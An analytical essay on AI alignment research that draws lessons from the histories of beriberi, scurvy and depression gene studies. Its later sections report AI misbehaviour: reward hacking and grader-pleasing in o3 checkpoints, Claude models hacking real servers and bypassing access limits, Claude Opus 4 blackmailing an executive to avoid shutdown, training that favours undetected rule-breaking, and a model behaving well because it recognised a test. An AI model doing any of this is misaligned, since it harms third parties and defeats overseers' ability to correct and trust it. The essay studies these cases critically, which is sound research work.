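In 1880 about a third of the Japanese Navy had beriberi, which numbs and paralyses the legs and can stop the heart. James Lind Library's *Kanehiro Takaki and the control of beriberi in the Japanese Navy* describes how Takaki, a naval doctor, noticed that prisoners and sailors often fell ill, while officers, who ate better, rarely did. He measured the nitrogen and carbon in each group's food, which roughly compares protein with everything else. Healthy diets had about 15 parts of carbon to one of nitrogen, while diets with more than 28 parts nearly always went with beriberi. Takaki concluded that sailors needed more protein.

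Two long voyages seemed to prove Takaki right. The training ship *Ryujo* left Japan in December 1882 with 376 men, of whom 169 developed beriberi and 25 died. So many were ill that the ship had to stop in Hawaii, where the patients recovered after the ship took on meat and vegetables. Takaki then persuaded the government to send another ship, the *Tsukuba*, along the same route in 1884 with a protein-rich diet. Only 14 of its 333 men fell ill, none died, and those 14 had not eaten the new meals. The whole Navy changed its diet. *Contemporary Theory and Research*, a news column from 1893, gives 718 naval beriberi cases in 1884 and none by 1889.

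Beriberi is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Takaki's diet worked because foods with more protein tend to contain more of the vitamin, and because the new meals contained less white rice, which has very little. Carter (1977) points out in *The Germ Theory, Beriberi, and the Deficiency Theory of Disease* that the evidence against Takaki's theory existed before he proposed it. By 1880 doctors knew that beriberi was most common in Japan's ports, where people had plenty of fish, and that it had broken out on ships whose crews lived on salt meat.

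When prisons in Kuala Lumpur temporarily adopted meals based on the Japanese Navy's, inmates still got beriberi. Hamilton Wright, who reported this in 1902, took it as conclusive proof that diet wasn't the cause. But he was assuming that scientists already knew everything a proper diet contains, an assumption Carter points out in similar arguments. The failure to repeat Takaki's success, which had led some people to a false theory, made others reject his correct claim that diet was the cause.

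Most beriberi researchers were looking for a germ. In 1886 the Dutch government sent a commission to the East Indies, where it found bacteria in some patients' blood. Repeated injections of these bacteria damaged animals' nerves, so the commission tentatively suggested that it had found the cause. Christiaan Eijkman, the commission's assistant, says in his Nobel lecture, *Antineuritic Vitamin and Beriberi*, that disinfection then failed to bring the hoped-for success. Other teams also found germs, but each tended to blame a different one. Carter lists eleven proposed causes, including an amoeba and a hookworm, and adds that there were many more.

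The Japanese Army's medical leaders also favoured the infection theory. One of them, Rintaro Mori, objected that the *Tsukuba* experiment had no control group. The criticism was fair, since the two ships sailed in different years, but it was a terrible reason to keep serving white rice. More than 27,800 soldiers died of beriberi in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 (Aoki, 2006, *Short History of Epidemiology for Noninfectious Diseases in Japan*). The Navy had hardly any cases in the previous war, against China, although nobody had correctly explained why its diet worked.

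Eijkman discovered the link to diet by accident. On 17 June, the keeper at his laboratory in Java began feeding its chickens cooked white rice from the military hospital to save money. On 10 July they began to stagger, and some became paralysed. In November a new cook refused to let civilian chickens eat military rice, and they recovered. Experiments confirmed that polished rice, which has lost its inner husk, caused the disease, while unpolished rice did not. A medical inspector, Adolphe Vorderman, then surveyed 101 prisons on Java with almost 300,000 inmates, and found beriberi about 300 times as common where polished rice was the staple food.

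Even then Eijkman had the wrong explanation. He thought the starch in rice produced a poison, and that something in the husk neutralised it. The results from both the chickens and the prisons fitted this theory. But his successor, Gerrit Grijns, found that chickens fed only on cooked horse meat also developed the disease, although they had eaten no starch. In 1901 Grijns proposed that some natural foods contain an unknown substance the nerves need. Eijkman had given up the poison theory by 1906, but researchers in Japan didn't settle the question until 1924–25, some forty years after the *Tsukuba* came home.

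### Genes for depression

The treatments for ulcers and beriberi helped people, but the gene findings show that work on a mistaken problem can also produce a steady supply of false successes.

Twin studies attribute about 37 percent of the variation in depression risk to genes. In the 1990s researchers couldn't cheaply scan a whole genome, so they chose candidate genes, ones that already seemed likely to matter. The favourite was a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin, a chemical that many antidepressants act on. Researchers asked which variants of these genes make people prone to depression, assuming that a few variants had effects large enough to find in a modest sample.

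*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a search in 2013 returned over 1,500 articles and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. When researchers pooled the results for 26 of these genes, seven reached statistical significance. But research groups kept disagreeing. Some researchers suggested that a variant might matter only in people under stress, and others suggested that they had picked the right gene but the wrong variant. Lakatos would have called these suggestions adjustments to the protective belt, and they led to another round of positive findings.

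In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border, Matthew Keller and their colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They published their analysis plan beforehand, used several definitions of depression, and checked for interactions with childhood abuse and other hardships. They found no clear evidence for any of the proposed variants. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

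Keller still thinks depression is heritable. In the University of Colorado's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), he attributes it to "many many variants", each with a minuscule effect. The strongest single variant known at the time raises the odds of depression by 4.4 percent, and reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 34,100 people. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments found a median sample size of 345.

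By a rough calculation, in a study of 345 people split evenly between patients and healthy volunteers, a common variant has to appear to raise the odds by about 35 percent for the result to be statistically significant. If the true increase is 4.4 percent, any positive result exaggerates it about eightfold or more. A team that tests 20 irrelevant variants at the usual 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one positive result to publish.

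There were warning signs well before 2019. Among gene–environment studies published from 2000 to 2009, 96 percent of new findings were significant, but only 27 percent of attempts to replicate earlier findings were. A test this large still came nearly thirty years after the first studies in the early 1990s. As late as 2022, *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*, by Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, reviewed candidate-gene studies from the previous decade.

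The problem was badly formulated, though someone could reasonably blame only the statistics, since the samples were certainly too small. Even a perfect experiment on those 18 genes would only have shown researchers sooner that they were studying the wrong genes and that they shouldn't have been looking for a short list.

### Warning signs and their counterparts in alignment

**Benefits that end when the treatment stops.** In alignment, the equivalent is a safety measure that changes a model's behaviour only while someone applies it, such as a filter, an instruction in the prompt or steering. Suppose the bank's probe blocks the chatbot's false statements for six months. The engineers could switch it off on a test copy and count the false statements. If there are as many as before they installed the probe, whatever produces them is still there. If a safety measure works through training, they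 could train the model further on harmless, unrelated material and see whether the old behaviour returns.

A relapse is only a reason to look further. A defender of acid treatment could have replied that stomachs never stop making acid, so patients should keep taking the pills. The bank could likewise keep its probe running. The evidence against treating acid as the problem came from a rival treatment that lasted 12 days and mostly kept ulcers away for a year. Alignment researchers would need to make a similar comparison by applying two interventions, withdrawing both and measuring what remains. The result matters most when somebody else can remove the intervention, for instance by downloading a model without its filter.

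**Several formulations of a problem can predict the same success.** William Fletcher ran a careful study of rice and beriberi, published in 1907, and listed three explanations that fitted his results: a poison in the rice, a lack of protein, or a poor diet that left people open to a germ. All three were wrong, and his results also fitted the right explanation, which he hadn't listed.

A model that refuses dangerous requests in a test poses much the same problem. Training may have taught it to avoid causing harm, to react to alarming words, or to behave well when it recognises a test. A thousand more requests of the same kind wouldn't show which, just as surveying another hundred prisons wouldn't have told Eijkman whether rice husks contained a food or an antidote. The testers need an experiment that separates the explanations, as the horse meat experiment did. They could write harmful requests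 in bland language and harmless ones in alarming language. A model that reacts to words would get both wrong. They would need another experiment to distinguish a model that avoids harm from one that recognises tests, and Fletcher's list is a good reason to include "something else" among the possible explanations.

**Effects that shrink as tests improve.** A probe might score 95 percent at first, 85 percent once its makers remove duplicated sentences, and 60 percent on sentences that someone else wrote about new subjects. If guessing would score 50 percent, most of the original success has gone. The engineers should plot these results in order of how strict the test was and ask where the line seems to be heading. (Whether even a stable score bears on the real aim is a separate question about measurement.)

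Border and colleagues' comparison with other genes could also be adapted for interpretability research. Researchers often pick out a feature inside a model, change it and report that the model behaves better. They could make equally large changes to randomly chosen features. If those work about as well, the original feature is not special, however plausible the explanation for its role.

### Scurvy as a false alarm

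All three histories, like Kimball's consulting stories, are included because people eventually found the mistake. They leave out sound formulations that looked just as suspicious, so they are a poor guide to how often these signs indicate a mistake. If 90% of mistaken programmes and 80% of sound ones showed relapses after treatment, seeing a relapse would multiply the odds of a mistake by only 1.125.

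Research on scurvy was a sound programme that would still have shown the warning signs of a mistaken problem. By the 1830s British doctors generally believed that a lack of fresh food caused scurvy, and they had long used lemon juice as the cure. The benefit lasted only as long as the supply, and many cases appeared in England and Ireland when the potato crop failed in the 1840s. The success of fresh food also fitted several explanations. Some researchers blamed a lack of potash and one blamed a lack of protein, while Wilhelm Koch argued in 1889 that scurvy was an infectious blood disease and that this could account for its connection with diet. Arctic explorers had also lived for months on fresh raw meat without getting scurvy, which contradicted doctors who blamed a lack of vegetables.

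"What is missing from the diet?" was the right question, although an observer in 1890 could have faulted this programme on two of the three signs. In 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich reported producing scurvy in guinea pigs by controlling their food. Five years later, Casimir Funk classed scurvy and beriberi as diseases caused by the lack of different nutrients. This theory predicts relapses, because the body needs a regular supply of these nutrients. Eijkman put the daily requirement for the beriberi vitamin at one or two milligrams.

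Shrinking effects would not have counted against the scurvy programme. Gilbert Blane, a naval physician, thought no known remedy for any disease worked as well as lemon juice. But this sign can also mislead, because estimates of a real effect can shrink too. If researchers first report a real effect of 4.4 percent as 35 percent, the estimate will fall sharply in better studies and then level off, whereas the estimate for a false effect should keep falling towards zero.

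Carter also gives a reason not to close a programme as soon as the signs appear. British doctors were so satisfied with their understanding of scurvy that they almost stopped studying it. Germ theory was wrong about scurvy and beriberi, but it raised researchers' standard for what counted as an explanation. People testing it also did much of the work that led to vitamins. Eijkman had gone to Java to help find a germ, and Carter thinks he probably kept the chickens for that research.

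The Navy was right to keep serving Takaki's meals before anyone could explain why they worked. It could also have tested his theory by adding meat to one ship's usual white rice and changing nothing else. Eijkman later tried something similar on chickens, adding meat to a starchy diet. The chickens stayed plumper but still fell ill, though somewhat later.

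## Checking an agenda's assumptions against the AI systems that were built

Eijkman could test his theory of beriberi on chickens, but for many years alignment researchers had nothing comparable to test their theories on. They reasoned instead about machines that nobody had built, typically agents that receive an explicit goal from their programmers and pursue it as well as possible. Developers have since built very capable systems differently, by training neural networks on vast amounts of text and then on tasks. An agenda that started from the older assumptions may be trying to solve a problem that these systems don't have.

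To check whether real AI systems contain the object that an agenda studies, someone can use the theorists' definition to identify what a system with the object would do differently from one without it. They can then look for that difference in those systems, and work out which of the agenda's conclusions would still hold if the object were missing.

A model can be useful even if part of it is false, so an agenda may still be useful when it assumes an object that is missing from existing AI systems. Alignment theorists can defend an idealised agent by showing that small departures from the ideal change their conclusions only slightly. They can instead reply that the theory is about future systems, which is fair as long as they say what would cause those systems to have the object.

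### The power-seeking theorems

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alex Turner and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves that in many such models, the optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown.

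A small case shows why. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick any of *n* other outcomes. Draw a reward for each of the *n* + 1 outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so

$$P(\text{the optimal choice avoids shutdown}) = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

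The chance that the agent stays on is 50 percent with one outcome other than being shut off, 90 percent with nine and 99 percent with 99. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, and nobody has to give the agent a goal of surviving. It stays on because most of the outcomes are only available to an agent that is on.

The general theorems count rearrangements of the rewards, so they don't need a random draw. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 3 and 1 to three outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Two of them put the 10 on shutdown, and four put it on another outcome.

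The mathematics is sound, but it takes several more premises to reach a conclusion about a trained model:

- For most reward functions, an optimal policy avoids shutdown.
- The developers' reward function resembles most reward functions in this respect.
- Training produces a policy that is at least roughly optimal for that function, even in situations where someone could shut the system down.
- The system can recognise and reach many outcomes that require it to stay on.
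- The trained system will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

Only the first premise is a theorem. The premise about the developers' reward function is doubtful because developers don't choose reward functions at random. Suppose they fix the reward for shutdown at 0.95, and the rewards for the other outcomes are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With nine other outcomes, the optimal choice avoids shutdown only 37 percent of the time. With 99, it avoids shutdown over 99 percent of the time, so a high reward for shutdown gives little protection once the agent has many options. A reward above 1 would make shutdown optimal every time, at least in this toy case.

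Turner soon weakened the premise that the policy is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, which someone can redirect towards other outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes. But Turner still makes the link to trained systems conditional, writing in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

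The AI systems that were built may not meet that condition. Suppose developers train a network on coding tasks in which nobody ever tries to shut it down. A network that would accept shutdown and one that would resist it could earn exactly the same reward, so which one training produces depends on the text the network learned from, its architecture and how it generalises. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't show how many trained networks would resist.

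Turner's use of the result also changed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he cited the 2021 paper as a reason to doubt that maximising an objective is the right approach to building a safe system. The following year he argued that people were wrong to expect trained agents to aim at reward. Together, these views make the theorem more useful as a warning about one kind of design than as a forecast of what training produces.

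The worry about shutdown doesn't depend on the theorem. A system that plans ahead to finish a task may predict that being turned off would prevent it from finishing, and resist shutdown for that reason. This argument requires only that the system plans and gives enough weight to finishing the task, so a real model's resistance to shutdown would support this simpler argument at least as much as it supports the theorem.

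### Outer and inner alignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what kind of object training produces. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), argues roughly as follows:

- Training searches for a model that scores well on a base objective, such as a reward.
- The resulting model may run a search of its own, for actions that score well on some internal objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer.
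- Different internal objectives can lead to equally good scores during training.
- The model may therefore pursue the wrong objective when conditions change.

One framing splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that captures what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting the model's internal objective to match it.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and were clearer than most about what would make it irrelevant. If advanced systems are very unlikely to contain mesa-optimizers, and nobody builds them on purpose, inner alignment is not a concern.

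It is harder to check whether a trained system is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. This confirms that training can reward the wrong rule. It doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because an agent with a simple habit of running right would behave just like one that searches for ways to reach the right-hand end.

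Turner's objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from how reinforcement learning changes a network. In one of the simplest methods, called REINFORCE, the change in the weights θ after an action *a* in situation *s* is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the probability the network gave to that action, *R* is the reward that followed and α sets the size of the steps. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely, so *R* only affects how far they move. If the network never takes an action, even a large reward for it changes nothing. An action with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in a million attempts.

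From this Turner argues that:

- reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action;
- those computations may concern the task, or a habit, and need not represent reward;
- an agent trained on reward is therefore not, by definition, an agent that wants reward.

He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

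In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner uses this to criticise the split. He argues against trying to capture what people want in a loss function, the score that training tries to lower, and then training an AI on it so that it cares only about that score. He thinks capturing what people want well enough for a smart agent to optimise directly is harder than alignment itself, and also unnecessary. A piano teacher who rewards pupils with stickers doesn't need the stickers to capture what is good about music, and would be disappointed if a pupil cared only about stickers. If Turner is right, outer alignment is a mistaken formulation, because developers could reach their aim without solving it.

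One critic, the writer known as gwern, considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. For example, a chess program that looks ahead for moves likely to win is searching for high scores. Turner's essay excludes such cases only in a September 2023 note, which limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE.

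Part of the disagreement is about words, since an algorithm can optimize for reward while the policy it produces pursues something else. Others accepted that it isn't necessary to split alignment into specifying a goal and making the system follow it, but still found the split useful because solving both parts would be enough, even if there were easier routes. This seems right, but it doesn't help a team decide whether the specification is worth years of work.

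### What experiments on reward have found

Models often get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, for instance by writing the expected answers to a coding test into the program. Anthropic calls it specification gaming when a model satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit. Many people call it reward hacking and take it as proof that models want reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, which is about why:

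| | Earns reward in an unintended way | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about what earns reward** | Hardcodes the answers after concluding that this will score higher | Could hardcode the answers, but expects a grader to catch it |
| **Doesn't reason about it** | A boat in a video game spins in circles because training rewarded this | Solves the task without considering the score |

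Reward hacking alone can't settle the dispute, because both sides expected it. Hubinger's supporters can say that the base objective was faulty, which is an outer alignment failure, and Turner can say that training strengthened whatever had earned reward.

Tests of whether models tamper with the reward itself are more informative. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view. The result is some evidence against models that want reward above all else, but such a model might also leave the function alone if it expected to be caught.

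Højmark and colleagues tested motives more directly. They took checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. In one version's documents, a grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way of writing Python), while another authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation) favored ordinary for-loops. The other version's documents reversed the two preferences.

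The researchers then compared how often each version used comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader wants them} - \text{rate when the grader wants loops}$$

If the rates were 70 and 20 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. If the mention of comprehensions were all that affected the model, it would use them equally often in both versions, and the gap would be zero. If the model followed the other authority, the gap would be negative.

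The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while comparisons between other authorities stayed much flatter and near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but the early checkpoint's behaviour changed little.

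They validated the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Since even the ordinary version's gap was well above zero, the rise during o3's training is more informative than a positive gap at any one stage.

These findings favour the view that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader. They fit poorly with Turner's 2022 essay, and one example fits especially poorly. Someone asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number and included what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. That is very close to choosing the reward over the pizza, though one example doesn't show that a model does so reliably.

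Turner has since withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, that an agent can't come to seek reward early in training because it won't yet have learned what reward is. But a language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts it won't arise spontaneously.

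The experiment doesn't show what the model's ultimate goal is. The model may value the grader's approval for itself or use that approval to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead aim to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be deployed regardless of its reward. The difference matters for safety. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who first saw o3's reasoning often found it less worrying because they thought the model was only seeking reward on its current task.

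### Unintended actions and shutdown resistance

Developers' incident reports are less controlled than experiments, but they describe what models did on real websites and servers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups the cases into four categories. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
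- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

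Anthropic considered its earlier security incidents significantly more severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

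Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts would have given the model no opportunity for such behaviour, so the search doesn't measure how often it happens when a model has the chance. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

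The models in the four earlier cases may have believed they were in a simulation, but that can't be the whole explanation for their behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked it, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

These incidents are also poor evidence that the models had goals of their own. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence. Their behavior looks more like that of a model that gives too much weight to its task and too little to the limits on what it may do.

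*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how training could produce this, starting from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1, and an agent finishes half its tasks if it obeys the rules and 90 percent if it breaks them. A monitor catches some violations, and each one caught subtracts 2 from the reward. If the monitor catches a quarter of them, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and obeying them earns 0.5. But if more training makes the agent better at hiding violations and the monitor catches only a tenth, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the training has made the agent less safe.

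Baum's argument holds whether or not the agent wants reward. If Turner is right that reward strengthens whatever came before it, reward still strengthens undetected violations. Both sides of that dispute should therefore have expected unintended actions like those in the October report.

Shutdown resistance is harder to interpret. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that it was about to be shut down, and in one run it threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports rates of blackmail and similar behaviour as high as 96 percent. Such behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Someone who believes the power-seeking argument would have predicted this.

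But so would someone who thinks models copy what they read. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. If changing what a model learns about AI is enough to stop the behaviour, that favours the copying explanation, though training against blackmail might also teach a model to recognise blackmail tests.

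The power-seeking argument implies that a model should resist shutdown more when staying on leaves it with more ways to get what it wants. If the model is copying stories, the number of options should matter less than how much the scenario resembles a thriller. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could vary both factors and count how often the model resists in each version.

Anthropic's case studies from July 2026 suggest that models sometimes act on aims nobody assigned. They describe models going against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. These cases show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

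### Whether language models made values easy to specify

The third dispute is about human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned that it would be hard to tell a powerful AI what people want. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device throws her out. Nate Soares used the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

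GPT-4 didn't behave like the broom. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written in 2023, Matthew Barnett argues that this should have changed MIRI's view:

- MIRI researchers thought it would be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes as people do, and separately hard to make an AI pursue it.
- GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and people can see its judgements by asking.
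- Developers could therefore use such a model as an adequate function for judging outcomes.
- So the first of MIRI's problems is easier than they thought, and alignment as a whole is probably somewhat easier too.

Barnett's argument depends on an AI giving its judgements about human values in a form people can use. A superintelligence that understood everyone's values but didn't reveal them would not help. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

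Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into its preferences. On this view, complexity matters because a complicated goal is harder to get into the preferences intact, even if the system already understands it.

Rob Bensinger asked how GPT-4 would help with alignment. He argued that a programmer could also write a short program that phones a random person and asks what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves much of alignment. Critics answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. One critic suggested making systems reason in words that people can read. Bensinger asked whether such ideas solve a major part of the problem or only open up new research, and the discussion didn't settle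 it.

The value function Barnett describes may also fail when a system searches for plans that score highly on it. Suppose GPT-4 gives a terrible plan top marks only once in 10,000 times. That error rate is excellent for someone asking about one plan, but a system that searches through 10,000 terrible plans has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that gets top marks. Barnett would reply that MIRI's stories were about ordinary human judgement, so it is unfair to demand more of GPT-4. That is a good point about the history, but it doesn't make the function safe for a powerful optimiser.

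Barnett has the better case about what kind of AI was built. In a restatement written a year later, which accompanies *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett says people around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that follows a programmed goal exactly, whereas current language models usually do what users mean. An agenda that assumes programmers must write a utility function by hand studies a system that the leading developers don't build.

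The 2026 incidents, however, support Yudkowsky and Bensinger's distinction. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility of real harm and attacked anyway, so the trouble was not that it hadn't been told what harm is. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* accepts that a model might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour generalises. It did generalise in most ordinary use, but less well in long tasks where a rule stood in the way.

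| Finding | What it favours | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Models exploit flaws in their tests | Neither side of the reward dispute | Both sides predicted it |
| Claude almost never rewrote its reward function | Turner's view that models don't want reward for itself | A cautious reward-seeker might also refrain |
| o3 increasingly sided with its grader | The view that training can produce reward-seeking | The model's final goal is unknown |
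| Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when facing replacement | Power-seeking or copied stories | Both predict it |
| Claude broke limits to finish assigned tasks | Understanding a rule is different from following it | Faulty incentives explain it without any hidden goal |
| GPT-4 follows ordinary instructions as intended | Barnett's claim that values became easier to specify | MIRI was more worried about much more capable systems |

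### Telling a clarified theory from a revised one

When evidence goes against a theory, its supporters often reply that critics misunderstood it, and sometimes they are right. But a reply that changes what the theory implies can sound identical to one that only clarifies what it already implied.

The first check is whether a reply to the evidence appears in a text that predates it. MIRI's main reply passes. Barnett quotes MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, written before GPT-4, which states that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because its developers must also build it to pursue them.

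MIRI's position is weaker if it claims that specifying values never seemed hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He may have meant a much higher standard than answering questions as well as an average person, but if so, that standard should appear in the earlier texts. One reviewer of Barnett's post thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023 and that people were forgetting this. Another MIRI comment that Barnett quotes concedes that language ability arrived earlier than expected and calls this an update, which is a respectable way to revise a view.

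If the new version of a theory allows a result that the old one ruled out, its supporters have revised it, even if they call the change a clarification. Turner's point that his 2022 essay was never about specification gaming is a clarification, because the essay already defined a reward optimizer as an agent that prefers reward to completing the task. But when he later set out what would prove him wrong, he added a requirement, absent from the 2022 definition, that the system try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. A model that reliably gave even numbers to please a grader, when users had asked for odd ones, could therefore count against the original claim but not against the later prediction. Turner published the stricter conditions in advance, so they are a fair test of the new prediction, but passing that test wouldn't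 vindicate the original claim.

A revised theory may be better than the original, and Lakatos would have called it progressive if it predicted something new, but its supporters can't claim to have been right all along.

When the texts are ambiguous, people who already know the result are bad judges of what an author meant. It would be fairer to give the old texts to readers who haven't followed the dispute, along with a list of possible results, some real and some invented. The readers would mark which results would have surprised the author. In Barnett's case, the list could include an AI that gives sensible moral advice years before it can do original science, and an AI that gives the same advice and then breaks into a stranger's server to finish an exercise.

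## Checking that measured progress bears on the problem

Even if an agenda's assumptions fit the AI systems that exist, its researchers can still measure the wrong thing. They can rarely measure their aim directly, so they try to improve a proxy, such as how often a current model misbehaves in invented scenarios. If the proxy has little to do with the aim, they can improve it for years without getting closer to the aim.

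Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, has a simple test for proxy measures: if you succeeded on the measure, would you believe you were nearer the aim? If not, you need a different measure.

The accuracy of the bank's probe fails this test if the chatbot misleads customers mainly by omission. A better measure would be how accurately customers can answer a few questions about their accounts after each conversation. This would be slower and noisier, but a good result would be much harder to explain away. Answering the team's question before any results arrive also helps, because people whose score has just gone up have a reason to believe it matters.

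### Validity and Goodhart's law

The team's question combines two older ideas. A measure has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality it is supposed to measure, such as honesty. Researchers check this partly by seeing whether the scores agree with other measures of the same quality and differ from measures of other qualities. As Wang, Han and colleagues explain in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a score can be valid for one use but not for another. The probe's accuracy may be a fair way to choose between two probes but poor evidence that customers are well informed.

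Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it admits to lying, by writing something like "I should lie now". If 90 percent of the lies in a benchmark came with such an admission, but only 10 percent of the lies in real use did, the detector would catch 90 percent of lies in the benchmark and 10 percent in use. A detector that caught 60 percent of both kinds of lie would be far more useful, but a team that chose by benchmark score would reject it.

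A benchmark might work well only for comparing detectors that nobody has tuned to it. Researchers therefore need to ask whether a measure tracks the aim now, and whether it would still do so after people, or a training process, had tried hard to improve scores on it.

### A model that recognised the test

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, had misbehaved in about 11 percent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80 percent of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

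Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers checked whether this awareness explained the good behaviour. They collected 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent artificial or fictional situations. For example, they found one by taking the model's activity on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting its activity on "The following is a real scenario". They then reran the scenarios while pushing the model's activity against these directions, a form of steering.

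Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was between 0 and 5 percent. Steering along ten randomly chosen directions never made the model misbehave, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

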